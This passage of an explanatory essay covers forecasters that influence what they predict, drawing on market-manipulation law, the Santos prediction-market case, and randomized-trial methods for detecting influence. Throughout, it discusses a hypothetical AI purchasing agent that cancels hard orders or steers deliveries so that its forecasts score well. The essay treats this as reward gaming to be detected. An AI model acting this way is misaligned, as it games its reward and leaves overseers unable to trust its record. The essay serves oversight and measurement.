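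### Dropping the intent requirement

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation already defines much manipulation by its effects. It covers trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. The regulator does not have to prove purpose, but traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Spreading false information counts as manipulation if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false.

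Intent still matters for the heaviest penalties. A companion EU directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. Carroll and colleagues note that UK financial regulation does not require intent for manipulation either, whereas US regulation does.

An effects-based rule may still fail to deter manipulation. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues that the EU's liability rules can fail to deter manipulation by AI, leaving the market to bear the costs. It recommends giving more power to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, and rewarding private "bounty-hunters" who help enforce the rules.

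In the United States, the legal scholar Gabriel Rauterberg has argued for a similar change in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025). The paper builds on Rauterberg's work with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, including the simulated traders that learned to manipulate a benchmark. US law requires both intent and a manipulative act, and Rauterberg argues that either may be difficult to prove against such a trading program. Complaints may not expose every case, because the other traders in the simulated market gained on the whole and had no reason to report the manipulator. A supplier that earns more for express freight would also have little reason to complain about the purchasing agent.

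Rauterberg discusses the FAIRR Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would have made people who deploy an AI system liable for its violations of securities law, whatever their intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. In effect, this would have replaced intent with negligence. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Rauterberg favours the general approach of closer market supervision and lighter penalties over severe penalties that require a high burden of proof. In *AI Alignment, Real Efficiency, and Financial Markets*, a set of slides for a 2026 conference, Rauterberg goes further and predicts that regulators will rely less on indirect signs of harm and more on direct rules about what damages a market. Davis Polk quotes Hall's call for Congress to legislate promptly instead of leaving regulators to work out the rules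 case by case, as they did with cryptocurrency.

A negligence rule changes the question from what the agent intended to what its owner should have done. Ashton points out that automation can turn a tiny risk into a near certainty. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of wrongly cancelling any given order, the chance of at least one wrongful cancellation in 1,000 independent orders is over 99%. A company that handles thousands of orders should therefore expect wrongful cancellations, and it could be negligent if it gave the agent unlimited power to cancel orders and never reviewed the cancellations.

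Reasonable steps would depend on who deployed the system. The purchasing company can restrict its agent's permissions and test it in a simulated warehouse. A customer using a trading agent through a broker's app can do neither, so a rule that put the whole burden on the customer would do little to prevent manipulation. The broker and the developer are better able to test the agent.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate a problem with dropping intent from the definition of manipulation. A system trying out actions at random may do something covert and harmful that its objective would reward. A definition based on incentives, covertness and harm would call this manipulation, although the system does not do it consistently. An overseer should still repair the damage, but one random cancellation is weak evidence of what the agent will do next.

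The purchasing company also can't decide which cancellations to forbid from their effects alone, because cancelling unwanted orders is part of the agent's job. The company could borrow the European approach and treat every cancellation that improves the agent's score as suspect until the records show a legitimate reason. A letter from the customer withdrawing the order would settle most cases without anyone having to work out what the agent intended. The company would find it harder to judge cases where the agent had a genuine business reason to cancel but would have kept the order if nobody had been scoring its forecast.

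## What happens when people bet on events they can influence?

Prediction markets put some people in almost the same position as the purchasing agent. A trader might buy a contract that pays $1 if a politician attends a speech. The trader then has a stake in the event, as a forecaster does once its forecast is locked in. Sometimes the trader is the politician and can decide the outcome. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural risk and distinguishes it from informational risk, which arises when a trader uses confidential information entrusted to them.

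### The Santos case

In February 2026 George Santos, a former US congressman, traded contracts on whether he would attend the February 24 State of the Union address. Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, had listed the contracts. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes the trades using the CFTC's order.

Santos bought his first Yes contracts on February 12 and kept buying until February 22. Early that day he asked on X whether to wear a serious or a bedazzled suit to the address. The Yes price rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his Yes contracts at a profit. On February 23 he posted that his trip had become "a nightmare" and suggested that the weather might cancel the address, and the Yes price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes later, he started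 buying No contracts, which get cheaper as the Yes price rises. On the day of the address he posted that he was watching it on an airport television. The No price rose significantly, and he sold those contracts at a profit too.

On July 31, the CFTC announced a settlement with former congressman George Santos in its first case alleging manipulation in a prediction market. Santos gave up his profit of $17,569.98, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban, without admitting wrongdoing. Kalshi had spotted the trades and referred them to the CFTC, according to Foley & Lardner (2026). WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports that the exchange separately banned him for life and fined him $71,356. Leaving the bans aside, a trader who faced only the CFTC's penalties would profit on average from such a scheme if the chance of getting caught were below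 about 50%. With Kalshi's fine added, the chance would have to be below about 17%.

The Justice Department had been investigating Santos for insider trading, according to NOTUS's *George Santos Settles Kalshi Insider Trading Case With the CFTC*, but the CFTC charged him with manipulation. Insider trading in these markets generally means misusing confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The CFTC has made that accusation against a soldier who bet on the removal of Venezuela's president and a Google engineer who bet on the company's search rankings. Santos's information concerned his own plans, so he had no separate source to whom he owed a duty. As Akin Gump points out, an aide who learned of his cancelled flight and traded on it might have faced an insider trading charge. When the purchasing agent knows it is about to cancel an order, it too has information about its own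 plans, and the company would want the agent to use that information when forecasting.

The CFTC relied on its fraud-based rule, Rule 180.1. In its order, the CFTC said Santos made "material misrepresentations and omissions" to influence the market. If he had instead bought No contracts, said nothing in public and stayed at home to collect the payout, the deception that the rule requires would have been harder to identify. Akin Gump thinks a manipulation charge could still succeed against someone who uses their influence over an event to profit from a contract. The settlement leaves that question open, because Santos made public statements and no court ruled on the charge. The silent version is the closest match to an agent that forecasts a late delivery and then quietly cancels the order.

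### Moving the price and moving the event

Santos sold both of his positions, so he profited from changes in the contract's price. A forecaster scored only on the final result has incentives similar to those of a trader who holds a contract until it pays out. Misleading people improves the forecaster's score only if they respond by changing the event or the record of it. An AI system scored on its predictions of tomorrow's contract price would have incentives closer to Santos's.

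Moving a price takes money or persuasion, and other traders can profit by correcting the distortion. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election betting market to find out how much money a manipulator needs. A hundred ordinary bettors received imperfect information about public opinion. One very rich bettor, a "whale", valued the contract ten cents too high and never revised that valuation. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully, and its presence raised the typical returns of well-informed bettors.

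Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for the distortion. Once the market settles, the error in the price equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in its valuation. A whale with 40% of the money that overvalues the contract by ten cents raises its price by four cents. The formula applies when the other bettors are right on average. When those bettors gave the market price full weight in forming their own views, the price recovered more slowly from a shock and swung up and down as it did.

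The whale in this model is simply mistaken and, unlike Santos, has no plan to sell at a profit, so the 40% figure does not estimate what a clever manipulator would need. The model also excludes any influence on the event, because public opinion in it drifts at random regardless of the market. Real prices could affect an election if voters treated them like polls, but Smart and colleagues call the evidence on this unresolved.

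The correction that limits price manipulation does not work against someone who changes the outcome of the event itself. If Santos had decided to skip the address to win his bet, a trader who found out would have bought No contracts too. That would have made the price more accurate without making Santos any more likely to attend. A contract can therefore be accurately priced even when someone has rigged the event, just as an agent that steers outcomes can have an excellent forecasting record.

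### When a bet outweighs the reward for doing the job

Many people who can influence an event already have a reason to want a particular result. *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov of the Brattle Group, 2026) gives the example of a basketball player whose team will pay him $50,000 if he scores at least 20 points in a game. He can also buy contracts that pay out if he falls short. A small holding is a hedge that would make up for part of a lost bonus, so he still does better by reaching 20 points, but with a large enough holding he does better by falling short.

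The table works this out for contracts that cost 40 cents and pay $1 each.

| Contracts he buys | Cost | His total if he scores 20 | His total if he falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 30,000 | $12,000 | $38,000 | $18,000 |
| 50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 60,000 | $24,000 | $26,000 | $36,000 |

The player is better off missing than scoring when the contracts would pay out more than $50,000. Ledgerwood and colleagues set the threshold at a payout of $50,000 after costs, which is slightly too high. The comparison should use the full payout, because the player has spent the money on the contracts whether he scores or not. In the last row, he would gain only $36,000 on the contracts after costs, yet he is $10,000 better off missing.

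They also argue that a holding below the threshold should leave the game unaffected. This is true only if scoring requires no sacrifice from the player. Otherwise, a hedge can change the result well before it makes missing more profitable than scoring. With 30,000 contracts, scoring is worth $20,000 more to him than missing, down from $50,000 without them. If he has a sore knee and would need at least $30,000 to play through the pain, he would now ease off, although he would have played hard without the contracts.

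The purchasing agent faces the same choice if its developer rewards it for both deliveries and accurate forecasts. After forecasting a 20% chance of delivery, the agent's Brier score is 0.6 points worse if the delivery arrives than if it doesn't. A delivery bonus of 1 point more than offsets that loss, but with a bonus of 0.5 points, the agent would gain 0.1 points by preventing the delivery. With the smaller bonus, it would gain by preventing delivery whenever its forecast is below 25%. Under the logarithmic score, the difference in score between the two outcomes has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every forecast.

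The bonus has to be larger if the agent can plan its forecast and its actions together. It can cancel the order and forecast 0%, which gets a perfect score but no bonus. Suppose the bonus is b points and the valves would arrive with probability q if the agent did its best. If it tried and forecast honestly, it would expect a bonus of bq and a Brier penalty of q(1 − q). Trying to get the valves is therefore better for the agent only if b is greater than 1 − q. A bonus of 0.1 removes the incentive to cancel an order with a 90% chance of success, but for an order with a 30% chance, the bonus must be 0.7. An agent with a modest bonus would therefore complete its easy orders and cancel the difficult ones, which may be where the company most needs its help.

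The player decides how many contracts to buy, and his team may never find out. An exchange can limit the danger by capping how much each person may bet. PredictIt, an older prediction market, had a cap of $3,500 per market in 2025, far too little to make a player give up a $50,000 bonus. But Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million. The purchasing agent's developer has an advantage over both the team and the exchange because it sets the two rewards and can calculate in advance where the incentive reverses.

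### Why surveillance is hard

Investigators usually look for manipulation by comparing suspicious trading with normal trading. Ledgerwood and colleagues give three reasons why this works poorly for event contracts.

**Each event is different.** An investigator looking into trades on a company's shares can compare them with trades on similar companies. Investigators can also compare Super Bowl bets with some bets at other bookmakers, but they have little to compare with a contract on whether the United States will acquire part of Greenland in 2026. The purchasing agent is easier to study because it handles many similar orders. An AI system that forecasts political events would be harder to study because, as with the Greenland contract, investigators would have few similar cases to compare.

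**It is unclear who has influence.** A public company's insiders usually hold the same few positions, such as chief executive or general counsel. But the people who can influence an event differ from one contract to the next and may not place the bet themselves. The basketball player could miss his shots in return for a secret payment from a friend who held the contracts. In a real case, a gambler received a two-year prison sentence for betting on the performance of a player who deliberately left two games early. A company knows which orders its agent is allowed to change but may not know whom the agent could persuade by email.

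**Trading histories are short.** Many event contracts last only weeks or months, which leaves little data to establish a normal pattern. The purchasing agent's forecasts are also short-lived, but the company, unlike an exchange, can combine records from hundreds of orders handled by the same agent.

Regulators also have no authority over most of the events. The CFTC can demand trading records from an exchange, but it does not supervise basketball games. The timing of a bet can be a clue. Hours before US forces captured Venezuela's president, someone bet more than $30,000 on Polymarket that he would lose office, and won more than $400,000. But Ledgerwood and colleagues warn that a system relying on complaints from losing bettors would produce many false accusations. The CFTC also has limited staff for investigations. A former head of its enforcement division put the division's size at under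 100 people (Randall, 2026, *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*).

The Santos case was unusually easy to investigate. The contract was about him, so nobody had to work out who could influence the event. He also made his statements in public, so Kalshi could compare the times of his posts with the times of his trades. If a friend had made the trades, or if Santos had kept quiet, the exchange would have had much less evidence.

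### Rules that do not require proof of intent

Kalshi's own rules avoid some of these problems by prohibiting the trade itself. Rule 5.17(z) bars anyone who decides an event, or has any influence on it, from trading contracts on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Kalshi does not have to prove that the trader intended to move the price, deceived anyone or used the influence. Before the Santos settlement, it had used the rule against two election candidates who traded contracts about their own candidacies. It fined one $2,246.36 and the other $6,229.30, and suspended both for five years.

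The rule is so broad that, read literally, it would stop voters from betting on an election, because each of them has a tiny influence on the result. It would also stop the basketball player from buying a small hedge that would still leave him wanting to score. And the exchange still has to discover that a trader has influence, which is the second of the three difficulties above.

The equivalent for AI agents would be a rule against scoring an agent on any event it can influence. A company could apply it by checking the agent's permissions, without determining what the agent intended. The company would not score the purchasing agent's forecasts about valves, but it could score another system with no control over orders on its forecasts of the same deliveries. However, the agent handling an order often knows the most about it, and the company would no longer be rewarding it for careful forecasts.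 Taken literally, the rule would also exclude any forecast that people read and act on, because the forecast itself could influence the event.

The CFTC has focused on which contracts exchanges should offer. Its staff issued their first guidance on the subject on March 12, 2026. They warned that contracts "based on the actions of a single individual or small group" may be open to manipulation, according to *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk* (O'Boyle, 2026). US law forbids exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. Regulatory Oversight (2026) reads the guidance as a signal to avoid bets on a single player's statistics, which would include the contract in the basketball example. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports that the staff also expected exchanges to monitor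 trading in real time.

On September 22, the staff took a firmer position on "mention markets", which are contracts on whether someone will say certain words, attend an event or interact with another person. They now presume that these contracts are susceptible to manipulation, so an exchange has to show that it has adequate safeguards. Randall notes that the advisory neither bans the contracts nor creates new legal obligations. The staff will consider four things:

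- whether the person who decides the event has legal or professional duties that would deter manipulation
- whether others could pressure that person into changing the result
- whether the public can verify what the person did
- whether the exchange has designed its surveillance and betting limits for that particular contract

The CFTC has since adopted two related rules. The first, a November rule on data reporting, requires exchanges to collect information about traders' identities, and the new reporting system starts on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to find a candidate who bets in their own name, but it won't expose a secret payment from a friend. The second, approved on December 4, covers contracts on activities that Congress singled out for special review, such as war and terrorism. Newsroom America's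 *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) mentions no change to the staff's position on contracts that one person can decide.

A company could use the four considerations to choose which forecasts to score. A question about next month's steel price would pass, because the purchasing agent has almost no influence over it. A question about Friday's valve delivery is closer to a mention market. The agent can decide the result by cancelling the order, it has no professional licence to lose, and a supplier might persuade it to accept a delay. The company can verify the delivery only if the agent cannot edit the receiving log. Before scoring that forecast, the company would need safeguards specific to this kind of order, such as requiring a manager to approve any cancellation made after the agent submits its forecast.

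## How can overseers measure whether a forecaster changed the outcome?

A company that scores its purchasing agent on forecasts of deliveries the agent can influence can use an experiment to estimate how many deliveries turned out differently because of the agent. The company needs enough orders and must be willing to randomly assign who sees a forecast or who controls an order. The agent's forecasting record isn't enough to make this estimate.

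### What an accuracy record leaves out

Suppose two purchasing agents each handle 200 valve orders. Each forecasts a 90% chance of delivery for 160 orders, of which 144 arrive, and 0% for the other 40, none of which arrive. Both have an average Brier score of 0.072. One agent had noticed that the suppliers for its 40 orders no longer made the valves, while the other agent cancelled its 40 orders. The order book shows the cancellations, but not how many of those valves would otherwise have arrived.

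Studying the record more closely would not show whether the forecaster influenced events. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A stricter check repeats this test within groups of cases, such as large orders or orders from one supplier. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learning program can pass such checks even when each forecast influences the event it concerns. The events then look as if they were drawn at random from the forecast probabilities, so an observer could easily conclude that the program merely predicts well.

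A forecaster can control an event's probability almost completely and still have a calibrated record. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of up to 50% makes the event's true probability one percentage point higher than the forecast, and a forecast above 50% makes it one point lower. The forecaster can therefore set the probability to almost any value. If it switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50%, it will look almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.25. If it forecast 0% or 100% instead, its score would be 0.01.

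Comparing outcomes after high and low forecasts also fails to show whether the forecaster changed them. Valves arrive far more often after a forecast of 90% than after a forecast of 0%, but any skilled forecaster produces that pattern, because it gives high forecasts to orders that were likely to arrive anyway. A more skilled forecaster sorts the orders more accurately, so the two groups differ even more to begin with.

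### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, solve this problem by ignoring the forecaster's judgement and choosing predictions by chance. Their test is for yes-or-no predictions and works as follows:

1. For each case, toss a fair coin to decide whether the prediction is yes or no.
2. Issue that prediction to whoever would normally receive it, and wait for the outcome.
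3. Count how often the event happened in the "yes" group and in the "no" group.
4. Use a chi-squared test to check whether the two rates differ by more than chance would explain.

The coin flip makes the two groups alike on average, except for which prediction the manager read. If the valves arrive more often after the manager reads "will arrive" than after "will be late", either the prediction caused the difference or the difference arose by chance.

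The chi-squared test measures how surprising the gap between the groups would be if the prediction had no effect. Suppose each group has 190 orders, and 95 arrive in one group and 114 in the other. If the prediction had no effect, we would expect 104.5 arrivals in each. For each of the four counts (arrivals and non-arrivals in both groups), the test squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The four results add up to 3.84. A total above 3.841 would occur by chance 5% of the time, so this result is about at the usual threshold.

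### How many cases the test needs

Working backwards from that threshold, Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the number of cases needed in each group. If the event happens at rate a after one prediction and at rate b after the other, then

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For rates of 50% and 60%, the first bracket equals 2.2 − 1.21 = 0.99 and the second equals 0.02, so N is about 190. For rates of 50% and 52%, N is about 4,800. N is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

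These sample sizes are too small for planning an experiment, because the formula gives the size at which a typical result just reaches the threshold. If the true rates are 50% and 60%, the observed gap will be below ten points about as often as above it, so a test with 190 cases per group will miss the effect about half the time. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which takes about twice as many cases.

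| True rates in the two groups | Cases per group by the formula (detects about half the time) | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 46 | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 190 | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 770 | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 4,800 | 9,800 |

A company with 1,000 orders in each group could therefore reliably detect a change of about six percentage points, but would often miss anything smaller. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates too close to tell apart with the available cases. They simulated the test with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases per group. Ten were enough to detect an effect when the prediction nearly determined the outcome, but 10,000 were too few when the two rates were almost equal.

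The researchers also ran the test on six public datasets, including medical records and census incomes, after adding artificial effects of predictions on outcomes. They used only a tenth of each dataset, since few organizations would let chance decide more than a tenth of their cases. With about 1,600 census records per group, the test was reliable for a wide range of effects. It did worse on the breast cancer data, which had fewer than 30 records per group and many more benign results than malignant ones.

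The test needed fewer cases in simulations where only wrong predictions changed the outcome. For example, a patient would have survived treatment, but doctors move them to end-of-life care because a program predicted death. Every such error makes the outcome match the prediction, so the rates in the two groups always move apart.

Adam and colleagues developed an earlier detection method, which tracks whether a model's accuracy changes after deployment. Gower-Winter and Krempl found this method less consistent than their own test, even though the earlier method used ten times as much data. The comparison may be unfair because they had to rebuild the method from a written description. A more basic weakness of monitoring accuracy is that accuracy also changes when the world changes for unrelated reasons.

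Gower-Winter and Krempl could not find a dataset made for studying this kind of influence, so they adapted the Open Bandit Dataset from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. For part of the data, the site had randomly chosen where on the page to show each recommended item. The researchers treated the left and right positions as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no sign of an effect in the women's section (p = 0.87).

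The effect in the men's section was tiny, and few recommendations led to a click. In smaller samples drawn from the men's data, the test detected the effect 9% of the time with 10,000 recommendations and 52% of the time with 100,000. In the women's data, it reported an effect in at most 4.2% of samples, about what a 5% threshold should allow. Discarding most of the recommendations that nobody clicked raised the detection rate in the men's data from 5% to 23% for samples of 1,000. This would help a company little, because it would still have to show all those recommendations to collect the clicks. The case study shows only that the test can find a small influence in real data, since the position of a shirt on a page is not a forecast.

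### Sealing real forecasts

A company can test whether forecasts change outcomes by randomly choosing which ones its managers see, without altering them. The agent forecasts every delivery, and the company then shows the manager a random half of the forecasts and seals the rest until the orders resolve. It scores all of them. Any difference between the groups comes from people reading the forecasts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests that randomly varying who receives a prediction may be the ideal trial for such systems, and describes a study that did this with risk scores for judges.

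Hospitals already run trials that measure a forecast's effect by withholding it from some patients' doctors. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that reads heart traces and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Among the 15,965 patients in the trial, 3.6% of those whose doctors received the warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The program also scored patients whose doctors got no warnings, so Lin and colleagues could compare patients with similar forecasts. Among high-risk patients, the warnings cut the death rate by about 31%, which shows that releasing the forecasts helped prevent the deaths they predicted.

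*PRERISK Study* (Kluivers, Neuman and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect. The team calculated a weekly risk score for 877 pregnant women with suspected or confirmed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder. Doctors saw the scores of only half the women and were supposed to admit those who scored 5% or above. Complications occurred in 41.6% of the women whose scores were shown and 39.5% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the result is also compatible with anything from 8% fewer complications to 22% more, so it doesn't show that the scores had no influence. The team had planned for 379 women per group, close to the 385 in the table above, to detect a ten-point change in the share who avoided long hospital stays.

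The trial by Kluivers and colleagues also shows how excluding participants after random assignment can bias a comparison. Doctors sent home 83 women whose scores called for admission. When Kluivers and colleagues left out the women whose care had departed from the plan, complications appeared significantly more common in the group with revealed scores (47.8% against 41.7%). But the women whose doctors followed the score may have differed from the rest in other ways. A company should likewise keep an order in the group assigned to have forecasts released, even if the manager never opened the forecast.

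Some hospitals hide every forecast from staff at first. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a program that predicted the length of 1,052 children's hospital stays under this condition. The predictions couldn't affect anyone's care, so they couldn't distort the measure of the program's accuracy. This method can't measure influence, because there is no group with released predictions for comparison.

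The comparison assumes that releasing one forecast doesn't affect the orders whose forecasts stay sealed. When a navigation app sends some drivers down a side road, as in the example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, it changes the traffic for everyone else. Similarly, a manager who reads one forecast of a delay may ask the supplier to hurry all of the company's orders. The sealed orders then also arrive sooner, and the trial underestimates the forecasts' influence.

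The company could reduce this problem by sealing forecasts for whole suppliers, or in alternate weeks, but it would then have far fewer independent units to compare. If it sealed forecasts by supplier, 1,000 orders from 20 suppliers would give it only 20 units. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested an alternating design that looks for changes in which cases appear. The design assigns the same prediction to all cases of one kind, then swaps the predictions after a fixed period. Ordinary changes in the world are unlikely to follow that schedule. In simulations with no influence, however, the method raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although its threshold was 1%.

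The way a company runs a pilot can change how people respond to the forecasts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates this with data from an earlier experiment on judges. It varies how predictions are assigned to cases, how often the model recommends action and how often the model is right, to see how each affects the judges' decisions and the measured effect. The people in a pilot may also be unrepresentative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which a sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population defies them. A company that piloted its agent with three friendly suppliers could get a similarly misleading result.

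### Taking away the means of acting

Sealing a forecast does not stop the agent from steering the outcome, because the forecast still counts towards its score. To measure the effect of the agent's actions, the company has to vary what the agent can do. After the agent submits its forecast, the company flips a coin to decide whether the agent keeps control of the order. If it loses control, it can no longer email the supplier or change the order, and a human buyer or an unscored program takes over.

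The replacement should have the same instructions as the agent. If nobody followed up with the supplier after the handover, the trial would count the agent's ordinary work as influence, as the no-action baseline does. With a competent replacement, the comparison shows what the agent does differently, although some of the difference may be due to skill.

The coin toss has to come after the forecast. An agent that knew in advance which orders it would keep could forecast 0% only for those, and the groups would no longer be alike. An agent that often loses control of its orders may still learn that planning a cancellation is risky. The company can limit this by taking over only one order in ten. It would then need about 2,140 orders instead of 770 to detect a change from 50% to 60% with 80% reliability, but it would take over only 214 of them.

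Because the forecast comes before the coin toss, the company can also compare orders that received the same forecast, which can greatly reduce the number of orders it needs. Suppose the agent cancels one order in twenty, each of which had an even chance of arriving, and this lowers the overall delivery rate from 80% to 77.5%. The company would need about 4,200 orders per group to detect the drop reliably. But if the agent forecasts 0% for exactly the orders it plans to cancel, the company can compare only those orders. None arrive when the agent keeps control, while half arrive when someone else takes over. A dozen such orders in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detection, and the company would get those 24 from about 480 orders overall.

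Neither trial detects influence from before the forecast, such as a dispute the agent started with a supplier to make a failed delivery easier to predict. To measure that influence, the company would have to give some orders to another buyer from the start and limit the agent to forecasting them. The trials also require a delivery record that the agent can't edit.

### Comparing accuracy as well as outcomes

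An agent that steers will make some deliveries more likely and others less likely, depending on its forecasts. These effects can cancel out in the average. The table gives an invented example in which the agent forecasts 70% for half its orders and 30% for the rest.

| What happens after the forecast | Arrivals after 70% forecasts | Arrivals after 30% forecasts | All arrivals | Average Brier score |
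|---|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement buyer handles the orders | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.21 |
| The agent pushes each order towards its forecast | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.17 |
| The agent works harder on every order | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.21 |

An overseer needs to compare both delivery rates and Brier scores. In the second row, the delivery rate is the same in both groups, so comparing only delivery rates would show no effect, however many orders the test included. The average Brier score does differ, and a test with about 290 orders per group has an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the third row, the delivery rate rises by ten points but the average Brier score stays the same, because the extra deliveries improve the scores of high forecasts and worsen those of low ones.

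Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge the same weakness in their test, which compares only event rates and assumes that a prediction affects every case similarly. When effects differ between cases, the test can miss influence, though a positive result still shows it.

Overseers can also learn from whether accuracy rises or falls. The heart-trace warnings made the program's predictions of death less accurate by saving some of the patients. Forecasts that become more accurate when the agent keeps control are more worrying, because an agent can raise its score by steering outcomes toward its forecasts.

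Even that pattern doesn't show why the agent acted. A sensible buyer with limited time might chase the orders that still have a good chance and give up on those that look hopeless. This would also push deliveries towards the forecasts and produce the second row of the table, even if nobody scored the buyer.

### Working from existing records

Sometimes an overseer has only past records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that an overseer generally can't tell from records alone how much predictions affected outcomes if the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same facts. Suppose the forecaster gives every order from a certain supplier a 20% chance of arriving, and few arrive. The overseer can't tell whether the supplier or the forecast was responsible, because the records contain no orders from that supplier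 with a higher forecast.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify several situations in which overseers can use existing records to tell whether a forecast changed the outcome. The simplest is when the forecasts already include some randomness, such as noise the company added to protect private data. Another is when the forecast has only a few possible values, so a small difference between two cases can produce a large difference in the forecast. Suppose the manager sees a red flag only when the predicted chance of delivery is below 30%. Orders at 29% and 31% are nearly identical, so if the flagged ones arrive much more often, the flag probably caused the difference.

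This comparison is reliable only for orders close to the threshold. It also fails if the agent chooses which side of the threshold an order falls on. For example, an agent might report 31% to avoid a flag if it had learned that flags lead to phone calls, which make its low forecasts less accurate.

Overseers can also use the records to separate the forecast's effect from the effect of the facts behind it if the forecast depends on those facts in a more complicated way than the outcome does. Suppose deliveries would normally become steadily less likely as orders get larger, but the agent's forecasts fall sharply for very large orders. If actual deliveries show the same sharp fall, overseers can attribute it to the forecasts, provided they assume that nothing else about very large orders causes it. The records can't confirm that assumption.

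Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas by adding simulated effects to census data. A model that took the original prediction into account could anticipate what would happen under a new forecaster when one of the conditions held, but including the prediction made the results worse when none did. *Performative Power* (2022) gives an example of a successful estimate from records. It uses an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, a 21% increase. This gives a minimum figure for the search company's influence over what people click.

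All of these methods require the company to have stored each forecast with the facts and the outcome, which many organizations don't do. The statistical tools are also new. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of the field, lists more versatile tests for this kind of influence as future work. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) notes that earlier research focused on making predictions accurate, and develops methods for drawing valid statistical conclusions when predictions change the data.

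### Events that happen only once

When a newspaper forecasts that a particular bank will fail, nobody can observe what would have happened to the bank without the forecast. An overseer can instead compare the bank with similar ones that received no forecast that week. Comparison cases are easier to find for banks than for many of the events in prediction markets, but a bank that attracts a forecast of failure was probably in more trouble than the others to begin with.

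The overseer could also build a causal model of how depositors in the bank-run example react to news. In that model, the published forecast could account for nearly all of the danger or very little of it, depending on how steep a response curve the overseer assumes.

The newspaper could still publish its forecast at an hour picked at random from twenty possible hours, while the bank records withdrawals throughout. If the forecast had no effect, the largest jump in withdrawals would have only a one in twenty chance of coming right after the chosen hour. If the largest jump did come then, it would be fairly good evidence that readers reacted, but it would not show whether the bank would have survived without the forecast.

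If a forecaster covers hundreds of separate events, the overseer could seal a random half of its forecasts to estimate the forecaster's average influence, even if the events are as varied as elections, mergers and court rulings. The overseer would learn little about any single event from that average, and could miss a forecaster that influenced only three important events out of 500.

### The cost of random and sealed forecasts

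Issuing random predictions means telling people things the forecaster doesn't believe. A random prediction of death might lead doctors to stop treating a patient who could have lived. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender who randomized its predictions of default would in effect be assigning interest rates at random, which regulators would not allow. Even for valves, a made-up warning may lead a manager to pay for unneeded freight. Sealing is easier to defend because it involves no false statements, and the people involved can know that some forecasts will be missing.

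But withholding a good forecast can also do harm. In the trial by Lin and colleagues, there was about one fewer death per 140 patients when doctors saw the warnings. Nobody knew before the trial whether the warnings would help. Now that there is evidence they do, a hospital would find it hard to justify hiding them from half its doctors to keep measuring their influence.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses this dilemma for hospitals that withhold risk scores from some patients so that they can update their models on cases the scores have not affected. The more a patient could suffer from having no score, the more other patients could suffer from an inaccurate one, so higher stakes strengthen the case both for and against withholding scores. Withholding them without consent could damage trust in the health system. Asking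 for volunteers avoids that, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may give everyone else less accurate scores.

Kluivers and colleagues obtained written consent from every woman, let doctors depart from the score when they thought it necessary, and had an independent board check for harm once after a quarter of the planned number had joined and again after half. A purchasing company can use lighter precautions, such as excluding any order whose failure would stop production. But this leaves the most important orders untested, and an agent may behave differently on those.

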